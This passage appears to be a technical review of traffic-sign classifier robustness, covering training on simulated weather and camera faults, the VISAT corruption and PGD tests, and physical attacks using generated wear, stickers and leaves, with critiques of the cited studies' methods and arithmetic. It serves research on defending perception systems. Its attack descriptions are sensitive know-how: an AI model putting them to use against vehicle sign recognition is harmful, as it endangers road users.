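The comparison is fair only if all the methods had similar prior information about the test conditions, and they probably didn't. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues don't state which images they used to train G. They probably used CURE-TSR's snow and rain images, since they trained at that dataset's severity levels and Robey's group had done the same. If so, the baselines had not trained on snow before the test, while the other classifiers had trained on imitations of the effect that produced the test images.

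Robey's group had run a fairer comparison in 2020. They let G learn from clean images and unlabelled severity-2 images, then trained the classifier with worst of ten. The baselines got the same severity-2 images with labels, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also stresses in its account of the snow experiment. These are the accuracies at severity 5, in per cent:

| Condition | Ordinary training | Pixel adversarial training | Worst of ten with G |
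|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 |
| Haze | 47.5 | 53.4 | 70.1 |
| Decolorization | 78.8 | 64.9 | 89.4 |
| Rain | 66.9 | 60.5 | 74.8 |

G beat the better baseline by 8 to 17 points in every row, so it added something beyond the mild examples. This is good evidence that a classifier can learn from mild weather to cope better with heavy weather of the same kind.

The table also includes a baseline that the 2026 study lacks, ordinary training with mild rain. It reached 66.9%, slightly more than the 66.1% that random variation reached six years later with the same kind of network. The training sets may differ, so this doesn't prove that the simpler method is as good. But a study that recommends learning to generate rain should include a comparison with adding the dataset's rainy images directly to the training set.

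Robey's group trained a snow model, G, on ImageNet photographs and their ImageNet-C versions, then used it to train a classifier for CURE-TSR. Accuracy on snowy signs rose from 52.0% to between 59.4% and 62.2%, depending on the method. When G had learned from CURE-TSR's own snow, accuracy rose to between 72.3% and 74.5%. The gain was therefore between a third and a half as large when G learned from a different program's snow. The baseline scores are identical in the two experiments, so the source of the snow is the likely cause of the difference.

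A model that learned darkening from GTSRB transferred better, raising accuracy on dark CURE-TSR images from 47.6% to between 67.8% and 73.0%. The larger gain could be because darkening is a simpler change than snow, or because the model had learned it from road signs.

### AugMix and the missing pixel attack

AugMix did badly in the 2026 study, which tested it without its usual consistency loss. This loss penalises the network for giving different answers to several altered copies of the same picture. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues instead used the same loss for every method, which makes the methods easier to compare but removes half of what defines AugMix. Their results therefore show only how random mixing performs and can't be used to judge the full method.

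The 2020 results for AugMix are also doubtful. Robey's group tested it on 50 ImageNet categories, where guessing is right 2% of the time. Its accuracy was 29.1% in fog and 29.5% in frost, but only 0.56% on brightened pictures, which are usually among the easiest. A network with ordinary training scored 26.9% on those. A score far below chance on an easy corruption is more likely due to a fault in training or testing than to a real weakness. The Lincoln Laboratory team itself cites an earlier study in which AugMix matched or beat the learned methods on brightness and contrast.

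More importantly for robustness transfer, the team attacked none of its classifiers with pixel perturbations after training, so its results can't show whether training on simulated snow makes PGD less effective. They also can't show whether pixel adversarial training worked. In rain, the classifier trained that way scored 3.9 points below the one trained on clean images, but without its accuracy under attack, we don't know whether it gained any robustness to pixel perturbations.

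### Thirteen camera faults

The weather simulated in CURE-TSR mostly affects the scene rather than the camera. In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) simulated 13 camera faults, including dirt, raindrops, ice and scratches on the lens, dead pixels on the sensor, and software that fails to remove noise. They varied the settings of these faults to produce 103 damaged versions of each dataset.

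They used GTSRB, a Belgian dataset and an Italian one, and three networks pretrained on ImageNet (AlexNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2). To make the datasets comparable, they sorted the signs into nine broad categories by colour, shape and content, which reduced GTSRB's 43 types to eight categories. Choosing a category is much easier than naming the exact sign, and dirt over one digit of a speed limit may not affect the result.

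The group laid stock pictures of dirt (36), rain (5) and ice (4) over the cropped signs. Because the signs were already cropped, the dirt can't land on the road beside them, as it often does in CURE-TSR, but it may have the wrong scale. A sign might take up 50 pixels of a frame 1,600 pixels wide, and a smear 100 pixels across would cover it completely. If the program shrinks a picture of the whole lens to fit the crop, the same smear is only about 3 pixels wide.

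In a 2023 follow-up, Atif and three of the same colleagues added all 103 versions to the training set. The next table combines the two studies and gives the accuracy, in per cent, of whichever network did best on the most harmful picture of each kind. The column for three images comes from the 2022 study, whose networks trained only on clean signs.

| Signs | Fault | One image, clean training | Three images, clean training | One image, fault training |
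|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Dirt | 97.0 | 100 | 100 |
| German | Rain | 86.4 | 99.8 | 100 |
| German | Ice | 72.9 | 97.6 | 100 |
| Belgian | Dirt | 97.8 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Belgian | Rain | 86.4 | 88.6 | 99.7 |
| Belgian | Ice | 60.3 | 62.5 | 97.6 |
| Italian | Dirt | 84.5 | 95.0 | 97.2 |
| Italian | Rain | 79.0 | 88.0 | 98.8 |
| Italian | Ice | 36.2 | 59.3 | 89.4 |

Training on simulated faults helped in every row, most of all with ice, but it couldn't restore detail missing from a picture. On Italian signs at the worst brightness setting, accuracy rose only from 35.9% to 45.8%, because some of those pictures are almost entirely white.

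The fault-trained networks were also more accurate on clean pictures. Errors fell from 82 to none among 12,570 German images, from 46 to 9 among 1,159 Italian ones, and from 7 to 3 among 2,505 Belgian ones. Robustness often reduces clean accuracy, so this is a good result, but the faults may not explain all of the improvement. Both kinds of network trained for ten passes through their data, but the damaged versions made the fault-trained networks' training set 104 times as large, giving them about 104 times as many training steps. Training a network on clean pictures for equally long would show how much of the improvement came from the faults.

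The test is also easier than it looks, because the same 36 dirt pictures and 4 ice pictures appear in both training and testing. Although the signs are new to the network, it could learn to ignore a particular patch of ice without learning anything general about ice. Keeping six of the dirt pictures for testing only would have given a much better idea of how the network handles a dirty lens on the road.

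The researchers tried to explain the differences with LIME, a tool that highlights the parts of a picture that most influence a network's answer. In 2022 they attributed AlexNet's robustness to strong features spread across the sign, so that a scratch is less likely to hide them all, but in 2023 they attributed the success of fault training to a reliance on fewer features. Both explanations could be true of different networks, but the evidence is a few heatmaps, and neither study tested its explanation by covering the highlighted parts.

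### Several pictures of one sign

A moving car photographs each sign many times, and Atif and colleagues used these repeated pictures to reduce errors without training on damaged images. Their network gives each of three pictures a probability for every category, and a second, simpler classifier makes the final decision from all these probabilities. On clean signs this method reached 100% on all three datasets, while the best single-picture networks scored between 96.03% and 99.72%.

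With camera faults, the benefit of using groups of three images depended on the dataset. Under the worst ice picture, accuracy on German signs rose from 72.9% for single images to 97.6% for groups of three, but on Belgian signs it rose only from 60.3% to 62.5%. The German and Italian images were taken one after another as the car approached the sign. The Belgian images were taken by several cameras at the same moment, so the sign doesn't get any closer.

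A simple calculation shows how far the pictures fail together. If a network reads each picture correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, a majority of three is correct with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For Belgian signs in the worst rain, p is 0.864 and the formula gives 95.0%. The measured figure was 88.6%, so the same rain overlay often caused errors in several views at once. The simulation puts the same overlay on every crop, but a real stain rarely stays over a moving sign, so the test may understate the benefit of using several frames.

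For German signs under ice, voting would give 82%, compared with the measured 97.6%. The second classifier can do better than voting because it uses the network's confidence in each picture. The choice of pictures may also have helped. The German losses come in steps of about 0.24 points, or one in 419, and the test set contains 419 physical signs, so the group seems to have scored each sign once. If the group used the last three pictures of each approach, when the sign is largest, part of the gain came from a closer view.

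Using several networks on one picture was less effective. It raised accuracy on clean pictures, but results under ice, noise or scratches were sometimes worse than with the best single network. A second picture of the sign adds information that a second network can't extract from the same damaged picture. Neither study combined several pictures with fault training, although a carmaker could use both.

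### Training on one fault and testing on another

A smaller experiment in the 2023 study is the most informative about unseen damage. Atif and colleagues trained 13 MobileNetV2 networks on the Italian signs, each with clean images plus a single fault, and tested every network on every fault. The table gives accuracy in per cent at each fault's worst setting. Its third column shows the most helpful of the 12 other training faults, which makes transfer look better because that fault is chosen after the test.

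| Tested on | Clean training | Best other fault | Same fault | All 13 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 74.0 | 86.1 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| Rain | 76.3 | 87.1 | 95.0 | 98.8 |
| Ice | 30.4 | 42.8 | 84.5 | 89.4 |
| Noise | 31.8 | no gain | 67.3 | 65.0 |

Some robustness carried over from one fault to another. Training on scratched lenses raised accuracy under dirt by 12.1 points, a little more than half the gain from training on dirt itself. Both faults put dark marks over part of the sign, so a network that learns to handle one should have some success with the other. For ice, training on the most helpful other fault gave less than a quarter of the gain from training on ice itself. Training on any of the 12 other faults failed to improve accuracy under noise.

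The CURE-TSR experiments show the same ordering. Training a classifier on mild snow prepares it for heavy snow. Training on snow simulated by another program helps less, and training on an unrelated kind of damage helps little or not at all. Mu and Gilmer found much the same with handwritten digits. If a classifier scores well on the 13 faults it was trained on, a carmaker therefore can't assume that it will do as well on a bleached sign or a type of dirt that the training pictures didn't include.

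Pixel attacks are even less like anything in these training sets. Atif and colleagues state that they assume the faults are known during training and don't consider attackers. The noise result is a reason to doubt that this training would help against attacks, since training on 12 kinds of visible damage didn't improve robustness to random pixel changes, which should be easier to withstand than chosen ones. Training on noise itself might help more, but confirming that would require attacking the noise-trained network.

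## VISAT, which applies corruptions and gradient attacks to the same models

Neither Atif's group nor the Lincoln Laboratory team attacked the classifiers they had trained on simulated damage. In *VISAT*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the same networks against both corruptions and gradient attacks. They didn't train any network on corrupted images, so the results can't show what that training does. The results could still show whether the network that is more robust to corruptions is also harder to attack.

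The images come from the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a collection of street photographs from around the world. Yu's group cropped out the signs, sorted them into 401 classes and set aside 30,283 crops for testing. They then applied all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions (the 15 main ones and four extras) at five severities each, producing 95 corrupted copies of the test set, or about 2.9 million images.

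VISAT tests two networks, both pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on traffic-sign images at 224×224 pixels. ResNet-152 is a convolutional network with 152 layers. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares of 32×32 pixels and relates the squares to one another. On clean images, the error rate averaged 7.7% for ResNet-152 and 7.0% for ViT-B/32 over five training runs.

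### Noise, blur, weather and digital changes

The table shows how many percentage points each group of corruptions added to the clean error, averaged over corruptions and severities. The figures come from a single training run.

| Corruption group | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 28.76 | 6.66 |
| Blur | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Weather | 22.64 | 16.64 |
| Digital | 6.31 | 5.65 |

The ViT did better than the ResNet in every group, and its lead was by far the largest under noise. The ResNet's noise result is worse than it looks, because its error could hardly rise any further. At severity 5, its error was 50.8% under Gaussian noise and 51.0% under impulse noise, which suggests a limit near 51%.

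A related set of networks shows where that limit comes from. Yu's group also trained a ResNet-152, with most of its layers frozen, to name each sign's colour. Under Gaussian noise of severity 2 or more, all five runs of this network had an error of 51.2466%, or 15,519 of the 30,283 images. Five separately trained networks are very unlikely to make the same number of mistakes unless they all give every image the same answer, which here was right for the remaining 14,764.

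The class is probably "other sign". According to *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019), only 82,724 of the 257,543 signs in the fully annotated part of that dataset have a named type. The other 68% are ambiguous, unlisted or of some other kind. The share in VISAT's test set would have to be lower, at 49%, but a catch-all class is still the obvious candidate. If so, a network with 51% error under heavy noise is labelling every sign "other", including stop signs and speed limits, and is correct only on the 49% that belong to that class.

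### Why blur did so little

Yu and colleagues attribute the blur result to the size of the signs. Most were far from the camera, so their crops were small and already blurry, and the networks had learned to classify blurry signs during training.

The order of corruption and enlargement probably matters as well. In YAMLE, a software library with an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, defocus blur spreads each pixel over a disc with a radius of 3 pixels at severity 1 and 10 pixels at severity 5. If a sign is 28 pixels wide in the photograph, enlarging it to 224 pixels makes each original pixel eight pixels wide, so even the strongest blur reaches only 1.25 original pixels. The same blur applied before enlargement would make the sign unrecognizable. The ResNet's error under severity-5 defocus was only 9.1%, so the blur almost certainly came after enlargement.

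In CURE-TSR, by contrast, severe blur was among the most harmful conditions, because Temel's group blurred the whole road scene before cropping. A real camera also blurs the scene before any software enlarges the sign. VISAT's small losses are therefore weak evidence that a classifier can cope with an unfocused or shaking camera.

The same order of steps may exaggerate the effect of noise. An enlarged crop is smooth, and noise added afterwards has a much finer grain than anything in the training images, whereas noise from a real sensor would be enlarged together with the sign. The ViT may suffer less because it begins by taking weighted sums over whole 32×32 squares, which can cancel much of the fine grain. Yu's group didn't test that explanation.

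### Snow, fog and the mislabelled rows

The appendix gives the error for every corruption and severity, averaged over five runs, but six of its labels appear to be wrong. Under "contrast", the ResNet's error jumps to 39.0% at severity 2 and falls to 10.1% at severity 3. ImageNet-C's contrast corruption keeps 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the original contrast, so the errors should rise steadily. Elastic distortion fits the jump much better, because in YAMLE's settings it can shift parts of a 224-pixel image by about 45 pixels at severity 2 but by less than 5 at severity 3, apart from some local bending.

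Moving the labels by one place solves the problem. The results seem to follow ImageNet-C's usual order, with brightness after fog and spatter among the extra corruptions at the end, but spatter comes right after fog in the labels. The table below uses corrected names, inferred from the settings, alongside the original labels. Each cell lists the percentage error at severities 1 to 5.

| Probable corruption | Label in the appendix | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/32 |
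|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 28.4, 34.4, 39.8, 42.9, 39.1 | 13.0, 19.1, 24.7, 32.5, 27.7 |
| Frost | Frost | 13.2, 21.7, 27.4, 28.7, 32.1 | 9.9, 15.3, 20.3, 21.0, 24.4 |
| Fog | Fog | 18.9, 23.6, 30.8, 35.3, 41.9 | 23.0, 29.0, 37.2, 41.3, 46.7 |
| Brightness | Spatter | 8.5, 11.8, 14.1, 15.3, 18.0 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.9, 10.6, 13.0 |
| Contrast | Brightness | 9.1, 10.3, 13.3, 22.0, 34.3 | 8.8, 11.1, 17.3, 36.5, 49.8 |
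| Elastic distortion | Contrast | 11.9, 39.0, 10.1, 13.1, 19.9 | 11.9, 45.0, 7.4, 7.7, 9.6 |
| Spatter | JPEG | 9.3, 23.0, 27.4, 28.6, 33.6 | 7.2, 11.8, 13.8, 17.0, 22.8 |
| Saturation | Saturate | 11.6, 18.7, 9.1, 16.1, 23.8 | 9.8, 15.5, 8.2, 13.9, 20.1 |

Some of these corruptions may also have been mixed up in the weather and digital averages. The noise and blur averages are unaffected, since the appendix figures reproduce them to within 0.4 points.

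Even at severity 1, snow raised the ResNet's error from 7.7% to 28.4%. Both networks did slightly better at severity 5 than at severity 4. This may be because the severity 5 settings use smaller flakes and smear them more, so fewer large white spots cover the sign.

The ViT leads overall but does worse than the ResNet on fog and low contrast, so the averages alone could mislead a carmaker choosing a network for a foggy region. With the ResNet as the reference model (100%), the ViT's corruption error (CE) is 41% for Gaussian noise and 63% for snow, but 118% for fog and 139% for contrast. Both fog and low contrast reduce the difference between light and dark areas, and at 5% contrast the ViT's error was almost as high as that of a network that always answers "other sign". The ResNet's contrast result varied a lot between runs (34.3% with a standard deviation of 10.3 points), so the exact gap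 on contrast is uncertain.

### What the colour tests suggest about fading

In the saturation row, only the first two severities resemble fading. They cut the strength of each colour to 30% and 10% of the original. Severities 3 to 5 make the colours stronger, so an average over all five is a poor measure of robustness to fading.

The corruption keeps the brightest of a pixel's three colour values and moves the other two towards it. A red rim with values of 200, 30 and 30 for red, green and blue becomes 200, 183 and 183 at severity 2, a pale pink close to white. A black digit with three equal values doesn't change. The result looks much more like a bleached speed-limit sign than CURE-TSR's decolorization does, although the corruption still bleaches every colour equally.

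At severity 2, the error rose by 11.0 points for the ResNet and 8.5 for the ViT. This suggests that both networks rely on colour for a sizeable minority of signs, even when the shapes and black symbols are intact.

Yu's group explored this with networks that separately identify each sign's colour, shape, symbol and text. They also made a stronger colour change, called colour quantization. A program reduces the image to three colours, picks the one most likely to belong to the sign's face and swaps that colour's strongest colour value with another, so a red sign may turn green or blue. The table shows the ResNet's average error in per cent.

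| Answer | Clean | 30% of colour left | 10% of colour left | Colour swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 8.9 | 14.1 | 21.5 | 32.9 |
| Shape | 8.6 | 12.4 | 18.2 | 26.6 |
| Symbol | 12.0 | 15.9 | 20.2 | 26.8 |
| Text | 4.4 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 12.6 |

Removing the colour more than doubled the errors in identifying shape, although the shapes had not changed. Yu and colleagues see this kind of link as a spurious correlation, meaning that the network partly infers shape from colour because certain colours and shapes often appear together on signs.

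The catch-all class is another possible explanation. Colour and shape errors both level off at 51.2% under heavy noise, which suggests that the "other" signs have their own colour and shape labels. A network that no longer recognises a pale sign and classifies it as "other" therefore gets both answers wrong, without inferring shape from colour or colour from shape. Separate results for the named signs would show how often this happens. The swapped colours, like the inverted colours in Zhang's list of simulated damage, are a poor model of fading. Reducing a small crop to three colours can also destroy detail, and a test with three colours but no swap would separate the two effects.

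### An attack that fools both networks on almost every image

For the adversarial test, Yu's group used projected gradient descent (PGD) with 20 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.2. In the main results, the attack raised the error to 99.96% for the ResNet and 100% for the ViT.

The size of a 0.2 attack budget depends on how the pixel values were scaled, which Yu and colleagues don't state. If the values run from 0 to 1, as is common, the attacker can change each one by up to 0.2 × 255 = 51 brightness levels, more than six times the usual limit of 8. Networks pretrained on ImageNet often use standardised inputs, which divide each value by about 0.225. On that scale, 0.2 is about 11 or 12 levels, roughly 1.4 times the usual limit.

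A change of 51 levels would be easy to see. It could cut the difference between a digit at 20 and a pale background at 230 from 210 to 108, and a person could still read the digit. But it could erase the 60-level difference between a faded rim at 170 and a white field at 230. For some worn or badly lit signs, the attack might therefore remove information that people also need.

The attack is still far more harmful than random noise of a similar size. The ViT misread only 12.9% of images under severity-3 Gaussian noise, which has a standard deviation of 46 levels. If the 0-to-1 scale is right, PGD made it misread every image while changing no pixel value by more than 51 levels.

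An attack budget this large hides any difference in resistance between the two networks. The attack failed on only about 12 of the ResNet's images and on none of the ViT's. The error rates would be the same if the ViT typically failed at a change of 4 levels and the ResNet at 1, or the other way round. The ViT does better under noise and snow, but its resistance to attack could be stronger than the ResNet's, equal to it or weaker.

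A smaller attack budget would have separated the networks, but two networks are too few to show whether corruption robustness and adversarial robustness are related. Even if they were unrelated, the same network would come first in both tests half the time. The ResNet and the ViT also differ in architecture and pretraining, either of which could affect both scores.

### Attack transfer between the ResNet and the ViT

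Yu's group also tested each network on images made to fool the other. Images made against the ViT fooled the ResNet, but images made against the ResNet left the ViT's error at 8.26%, barely above its level on clean images. The four-answer networks showed the same pattern. Images made against the ViT's colour answer raised the ResNet's colour error from 8.6% to 29.1%, while those made against the ResNet's colour answer raised the ViT's colour error only from 7.6% to 10.2%.

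This difference may have little to do with shared weaknesses, because a perturbation made for another network may simply act as noise, which harms the ResNet much more than the ViT. Mild Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 20 levels, raised the average error on the same answer to 22.2% for the ResNet and 10.2% for the ViT. At 31 levels, the ResNet's error was 37.3%. Adding random changes of the same size as the attack's would test this explanation.

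The appendix casts doubt on whether the asymmetry exists. Averaged over five runs, images made against the ResNet gave the ViT an error of 87.36%. Those five runs are supposed to include the one in the main results, which had an error of 8.26%. The two figures can't both be right, because even if the other four runs had errors of 100%, the average would be only 81.65%.

Many of the four-answer results are also identical, although attacks made with two different networks would not have exactly the same success. The ResNet's average colour error is 97.7737%, with a standard deviation of 2.8188 points, whether the images were made to attack the ResNet's colour answer or the ViT's. The results match in this way for every answer and every network.

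The likely cause is a copying mistake. The ViT's increases in error for the four answers add up to 153.3 points for both sources of the colour attack, but the appendix's separate table of totals gives 153.3 for the ResNet's images and 147.8 for the ViT's own. The totals were apparently calculated from the right data, while the rows for one source were copied over the other's. If the totals are correct, the ResNet's images raised the ViT's error slightly more than its own did, which contradicts the main results.

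Yu and colleagues discuss one set of near-identical errors, for the ResNet with frozen layers. They suggest that attacks on different answers have almost the same effect because only the final layers were trained on signs. That might explain why attacks on colour and shape look alike, but not why images made against a ViT should match those made against a ResNet. The ViT with frozen layers also shows no such pattern in the main results.

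Even the direct attack was less reliable than it appears from the main results. Over five runs, the ResNet's error under its own attack averaged 90.16%, with a standard deviation of 21.75 points. Four runs at 99.9% and one at 51.2% would give these figures. If so, the attack in the fifth run may only have made the network answer "other sign" every time, which is correct for nearly half the images. The ViT's error under its own attack averaged 85.10%, lower than its error on images made to attack the ResNet. A direct attack should normally be stronger, so the researchers may have reused perturbations made for one run's network on networks from other runs.

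### A version of VISAT that could test the link

A follow-up should use a range of small perturbation budgets, such as 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255, and state them on the original pixel scale. AutoAttack, which combines four attacks including one that needs no gradients, would be a better test than PGD alone. The follow-up should also compute separate perturbations for each trained network, including those from repeated runs.

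The networks should also differ only in corruption training. For example, the group could train the ResNet and the ViT with and without simulated snow, noise and blur, three times each, for a total of 12 networks. It could leave fog and the first two saturation levels out of training to test whether any gain extends to haze and faded colours. Scores for named signs, which are the ones that matter to a driver, should be separate from scores for "other" signs, because a network could get every named sign wrong and still be right about half the time.

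## Sign damage chosen by an attacker

The gradient attack on VISAT's networks changed pixel values in ways that don't occur on a road. An attacker can also use the kinds of damage that age and vandalism cause, such as dirt, rust, scratches and stickers, and choose the arrangement that does the most harm. Because this is the same kind of change as ordinary damage, comparing the two shows what the attacker's choice adds more directly than comparing fog with PGD does.

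*Adversarial Wear and Tear*, which Samra Irshad and colleagues posted in 2025, applies this idea to the whole face of the sign in an attack they call AdvWT. A revised version appeared in a journal in May 2026.

### A generator of worn signs and a search through its pictures

AdvWT has two parts. The first is a generative network trained on 2,272 photographs of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. It represents damage as a list of numbers, separate from the sign. Given a clean sign and such a list, it draws the same sign with fading, cracks, corrosion or dirt, and changing the numbers changes the damage. Synset uses this kind of generator to make realistic test images, while AdvWT uses it to produce the range of damage an attacker can choose from.

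The second part is a search that tries many kinds of damage on one sign, checks the classifier's prediction each time and moves towards damage that lowers the classifier's confidence. It stops when the prediction changes or it runs out of attempts. Unlike the gradient search over snow and rain, it needs only the classifier's outputs.

Irshad's group tested eight classifiers, including ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, on two small datasets. "Hybrid" has 2,199 training images and 604 test images of 14 sign types. "GTSRB-HQ" has 1,504 training images and 309 test images of ten sign types, all high-quality photographs from GTSRB.

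### Clean signs, randomly damaged signs and chosen damage

On Hybrid, ResNet-18's error was 3.48% on "benign" images (about 21 of 604) and 96.20% under attack (about 581). The benign images are clean, so this comparison does not show how the attack differs from random damage. In the defence experiment, Irshad's group define benign accuracy as performance on clean images and report it as 96.5%, which matches an error of 3.48%.

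The increase of almost 93 points therefore combines the effect of damaging the sign at all with the effect of choosing the damage. If random damage from the same generator caused errors on 15% of signs, about 12 points of the increase would come from random damage and 81 from the search. If random damage caused errors on 60% of signs, it would account for most of the increase.

The reported results don't separate errors caused by random damage from errors caused by the attacker's search, although the data must have existed. The search begins by damaging the sign at random and recording the classifier's answer, so the group only had to count how many of those first answers were wrong. According to the published pseudocode, the attack succeeds when the classifier's answer differs from its first one, which the group assumes is correct. If the random damage has already caused an error, a later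 correct answer would count as a success.

In another experiment in the same paper, a classifier trained without added damage correctly identified 90.1% of photographs of real damaged signs. This is the nearest available figure for ordinary damage. Real wear thus caused at most about one error in ten, compared with errors on nearly every sign under attack. The two sets of images differ in other ways, but a gap this wide suggests that the search caused most of the errors under attack.

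For most signs in these two datasets, a search can find a pattern of damage that the generator can draw and that fools the classifier. The results do not show how often sun and rain produce such patterns. They therefore support a narrower claim than the one in Automotive Testing Technology International, which reported in September 2026 that AdvWT had demonstrated how "naturally occurring damage" can cause misclassification.

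The benign results also contain an arithmetic error. The printed average for the eight classifiers on Hybrid is 15.23%, but the entries average 9.62%. This doesn't affect the comparison for ResNet-18. Even the corrected average is high for sign classifiers, and the other seven networks misread 10.5% of clean signs on average. Attacks on such weak networks may overstate the danger to a well-trained one.

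### Realistic damage and readable signs

An attack of this kind shows a weakness in the classifier only if people can still read the sign. Irshad's group asked 32 people to rate how natural the pictures looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Real signs scored 4.17, AdvWT's signs 3.66 and signs with computed shadows 1.66. But the study didn't ask people to name the signs, and a badly corroded sign can look natural even when people can't tell whether it once showed 30 or 80. The group also found that stronger damage raised the attack's success rate and made the picture less like the original, so some of the successes may involve signs that nobody could read.

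The attack also worked in a physical test of one sign. The group printed clean and damaged versions of a speed-limit 50 sign and photographed both with a phone, indoors and outdoors, from several distances and angles. The damaged print still misled the classifier. However, an attacker can't make sunlight bleach a sign in a chosen pattern. He would have to paint or print the damage, which is much closer to ordinary vandalism than to ageing.

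Simulated fog, snow, blur and changes in brightness didn't restore the right answer in the group's examples of speed limits 80 and 100. In one example, fog lowered the classifier's confidence in the wrong label from 20% to 14%. A car could treat such a low-confidence answer as an unread sign, so the share of confident errors would measure the danger better than the success rate alone.

### Ordinary stickers in random and chosen places

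Research on stickers includes the random control that AdvWT lacks. In *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) trained 11 networks on GTSRB and covered five types of sign with pictures of ordinary stickers. They matched each sticker to the brightness, contrast and blur of the photograph so that the networks wouldn't react to a sticker that was obviously pasted in.

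Randomly placed stickers barely reduced accuracy, even when five covered up to 20% of the sign. Stickers in places chosen by a search reduced accuracy to 22%, averaged over the 11 networks and five signs. The material was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the choice and placement of the stickers. Berghoff and colleagues had found harmful positions for a single sticker on most GTSRB images, but they didn't measure the effect of a randomly placed sticker.

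An arrangement chosen to attack one network also reduced the average accuracy of the other ten to 40%. This strong attack transfer suggests that the networks rely on many of the same parts of each sign.

Bayzidi and colleagues then put stickers on real signs and filmed them from a car that approached from up to 50 metres away. They compared their ordinary stickers with two attacks that compute a pattern, RP2 and the adversarial patch. RP2 also searches for sensitive places on the sign, while the adversarial patch computes only the pattern. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a few networks that the group selected by hand.

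| Sign | No stickers | Ordinary stickers, chosen places | RP2 | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 97.85 | 0.71 | 29.22 | 100 |
| Yield | 100 | 2.59 | 67.12 | 99.37 |
| No entry | 99.64 | 5.15 | 71.95 | 100 |
| Children crossing | 100 | 0.70 | 1.13 | 99.37 |
| Stop | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The ordinary stickers did the most harm while covering the least area, 18% of the sign compared with 20% for RP2 and 24% for the patch. Bayzidi and colleagues conclude that RP2 owed its partial success to the features it covered rather than to its computed pattern. A sticker over a digit still hides it on the road, where distance and motion can blur a fine pattern.

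The 30 km/h result is partly unavoidable. Only the first digit distinguishes this sign from the 20 and 80 km/h signs, so if stickers hide that digit, people can't read the sign either. No training could restore the missing information, so a good classifier would report low confidence.

The yield sign is a better test of the networks themselves. It is the only downward-pointing triangle in GTSRB, so a person could recognise it with 18% of its face covered, yet accuracy fell to 2.59%. Bayzidi's group attribute the stop sign's robustness to its unique octagonal shape and its four letters. The yield sign's shape is just as distinctive, so a distinctive shape can't be enough by itself to make a sign robust.

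*Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) uses images of leaves from several tree species and varies their size and rotation. Leaves also stick to signs without an attacker, so random leaves would be an obvious control. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) creates images that look like logos or graffiti but that a recognition system takes for a traffic sign, and reports that they also fooled two commercial systems. Such a logo has little in common with dirt or fading, even though it may look ordinary to passers-by on a T-shirt, so training on worn signs would do little to prepare a classifier for it.

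### How much depends on the classifier

Many attack studies test the same few classifiers, which makes their success rates hard to generalise. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) compared five general-purpose networks with three that are often used as targets. They trained all eight on GTSRB and on LISA, a dataset of American signs.

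The researchers made two kinds of perturbation. The inconspicuous kind favours shades of grey, to resemble dirt or graffiti, and the visible kind has fewer restrictions. For a physical test, they printed altered stop signs and moved a camera towards them. This table shows how often the three standard targets gave the specific wrong answer the attack aimed for.

| Network | Trained on | Inconspicuous (%) | Visible (%) |
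|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | LISA | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LISA-CNN | GTSRB | 1.71 | 39.14 |
| GTSRB-CNN | LISA | 52.01 | 61.0 |
| GTSRB-CNN | GTSRB | 2.71 | 4.62 |
| CNN-STN | LISA | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CNN-STN | GTSRB | 0.0 | 100.0 |

A study that used only LISA-CNN with its usual dataset would report a 100% success rate for the attack. When the same design was trained on German signs, the inconspicuous attack made it output the attacker's chosen class in less than 2% of cases. All six clean accuracies lie between 98.1% and 99.9%, so clean accuracy does not reveal these differences.

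A low success rate in this table doesn't prove that a network is robust. The measure counts only one wrong answer, so a network could score 0% while naming some other wrong sign every time. The attacks also had no common limit on how much they could change a sign. The changes computed for CNN-STN were almost invisible. They fooled the network in digital images but mostly failed in print, where larger changes might have succeeded. Each percentage describes many views of a single printed sign, so another sign could give a very different result.

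Pavlitska and colleagues conclude from their digital tests that the standard targets are easier to attack than the general-purpose networks. They describe MobileNetV2 as resistant to both attacks. But AdvWT succeeded almost every time against a MobileNet, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. Resistance to one way of altering a sign may therefore be a poor predictor of resistance to another, although the two studies also used different training images.

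Irshad's group tested eight networks, so their results don't depend on one weak target. In the 2025 version, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer did better than ResNet-18, but AdvWT still succeeded on 84% to 92% of images. A bigger concern is the small size of the group's training sets, Hybrid and GTSRB-HQ. Pavlitska's group suspect that networks trained on LISA were easier to attack because LISA has only about 6,800 images, and Hybrid and GTSRB-HQ have fewer than half as many. Running AdvWT against a network trained on all of GTSRB, which has nearly 52,000 images, would show how much the size of the training set matters.

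### Why training on damage could help more here

Adversarial wear looks very different from a small L∞ perturbation. AdvWT made clearly measurable changes to about 35% of the image, in separate patches. Training on dirt and fading exposes the network to images much like those the attacker chooses from, but almost nothing in the dirt images resembles PGD's pixel changes.

An attacker can find even rare harmful patterns with enough attempts, but training can make those patterns rarer. If 1% of damage patterns fool a network, an attacker who tries 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding one that works. If training on random damage lowers that share to 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%, and at 0.01% it is 3%. A directed search like AdvWT's will do better because it uses the results of earlier attempts. But training that removes most harmful patterns should still make the remaining ones harder to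 find.

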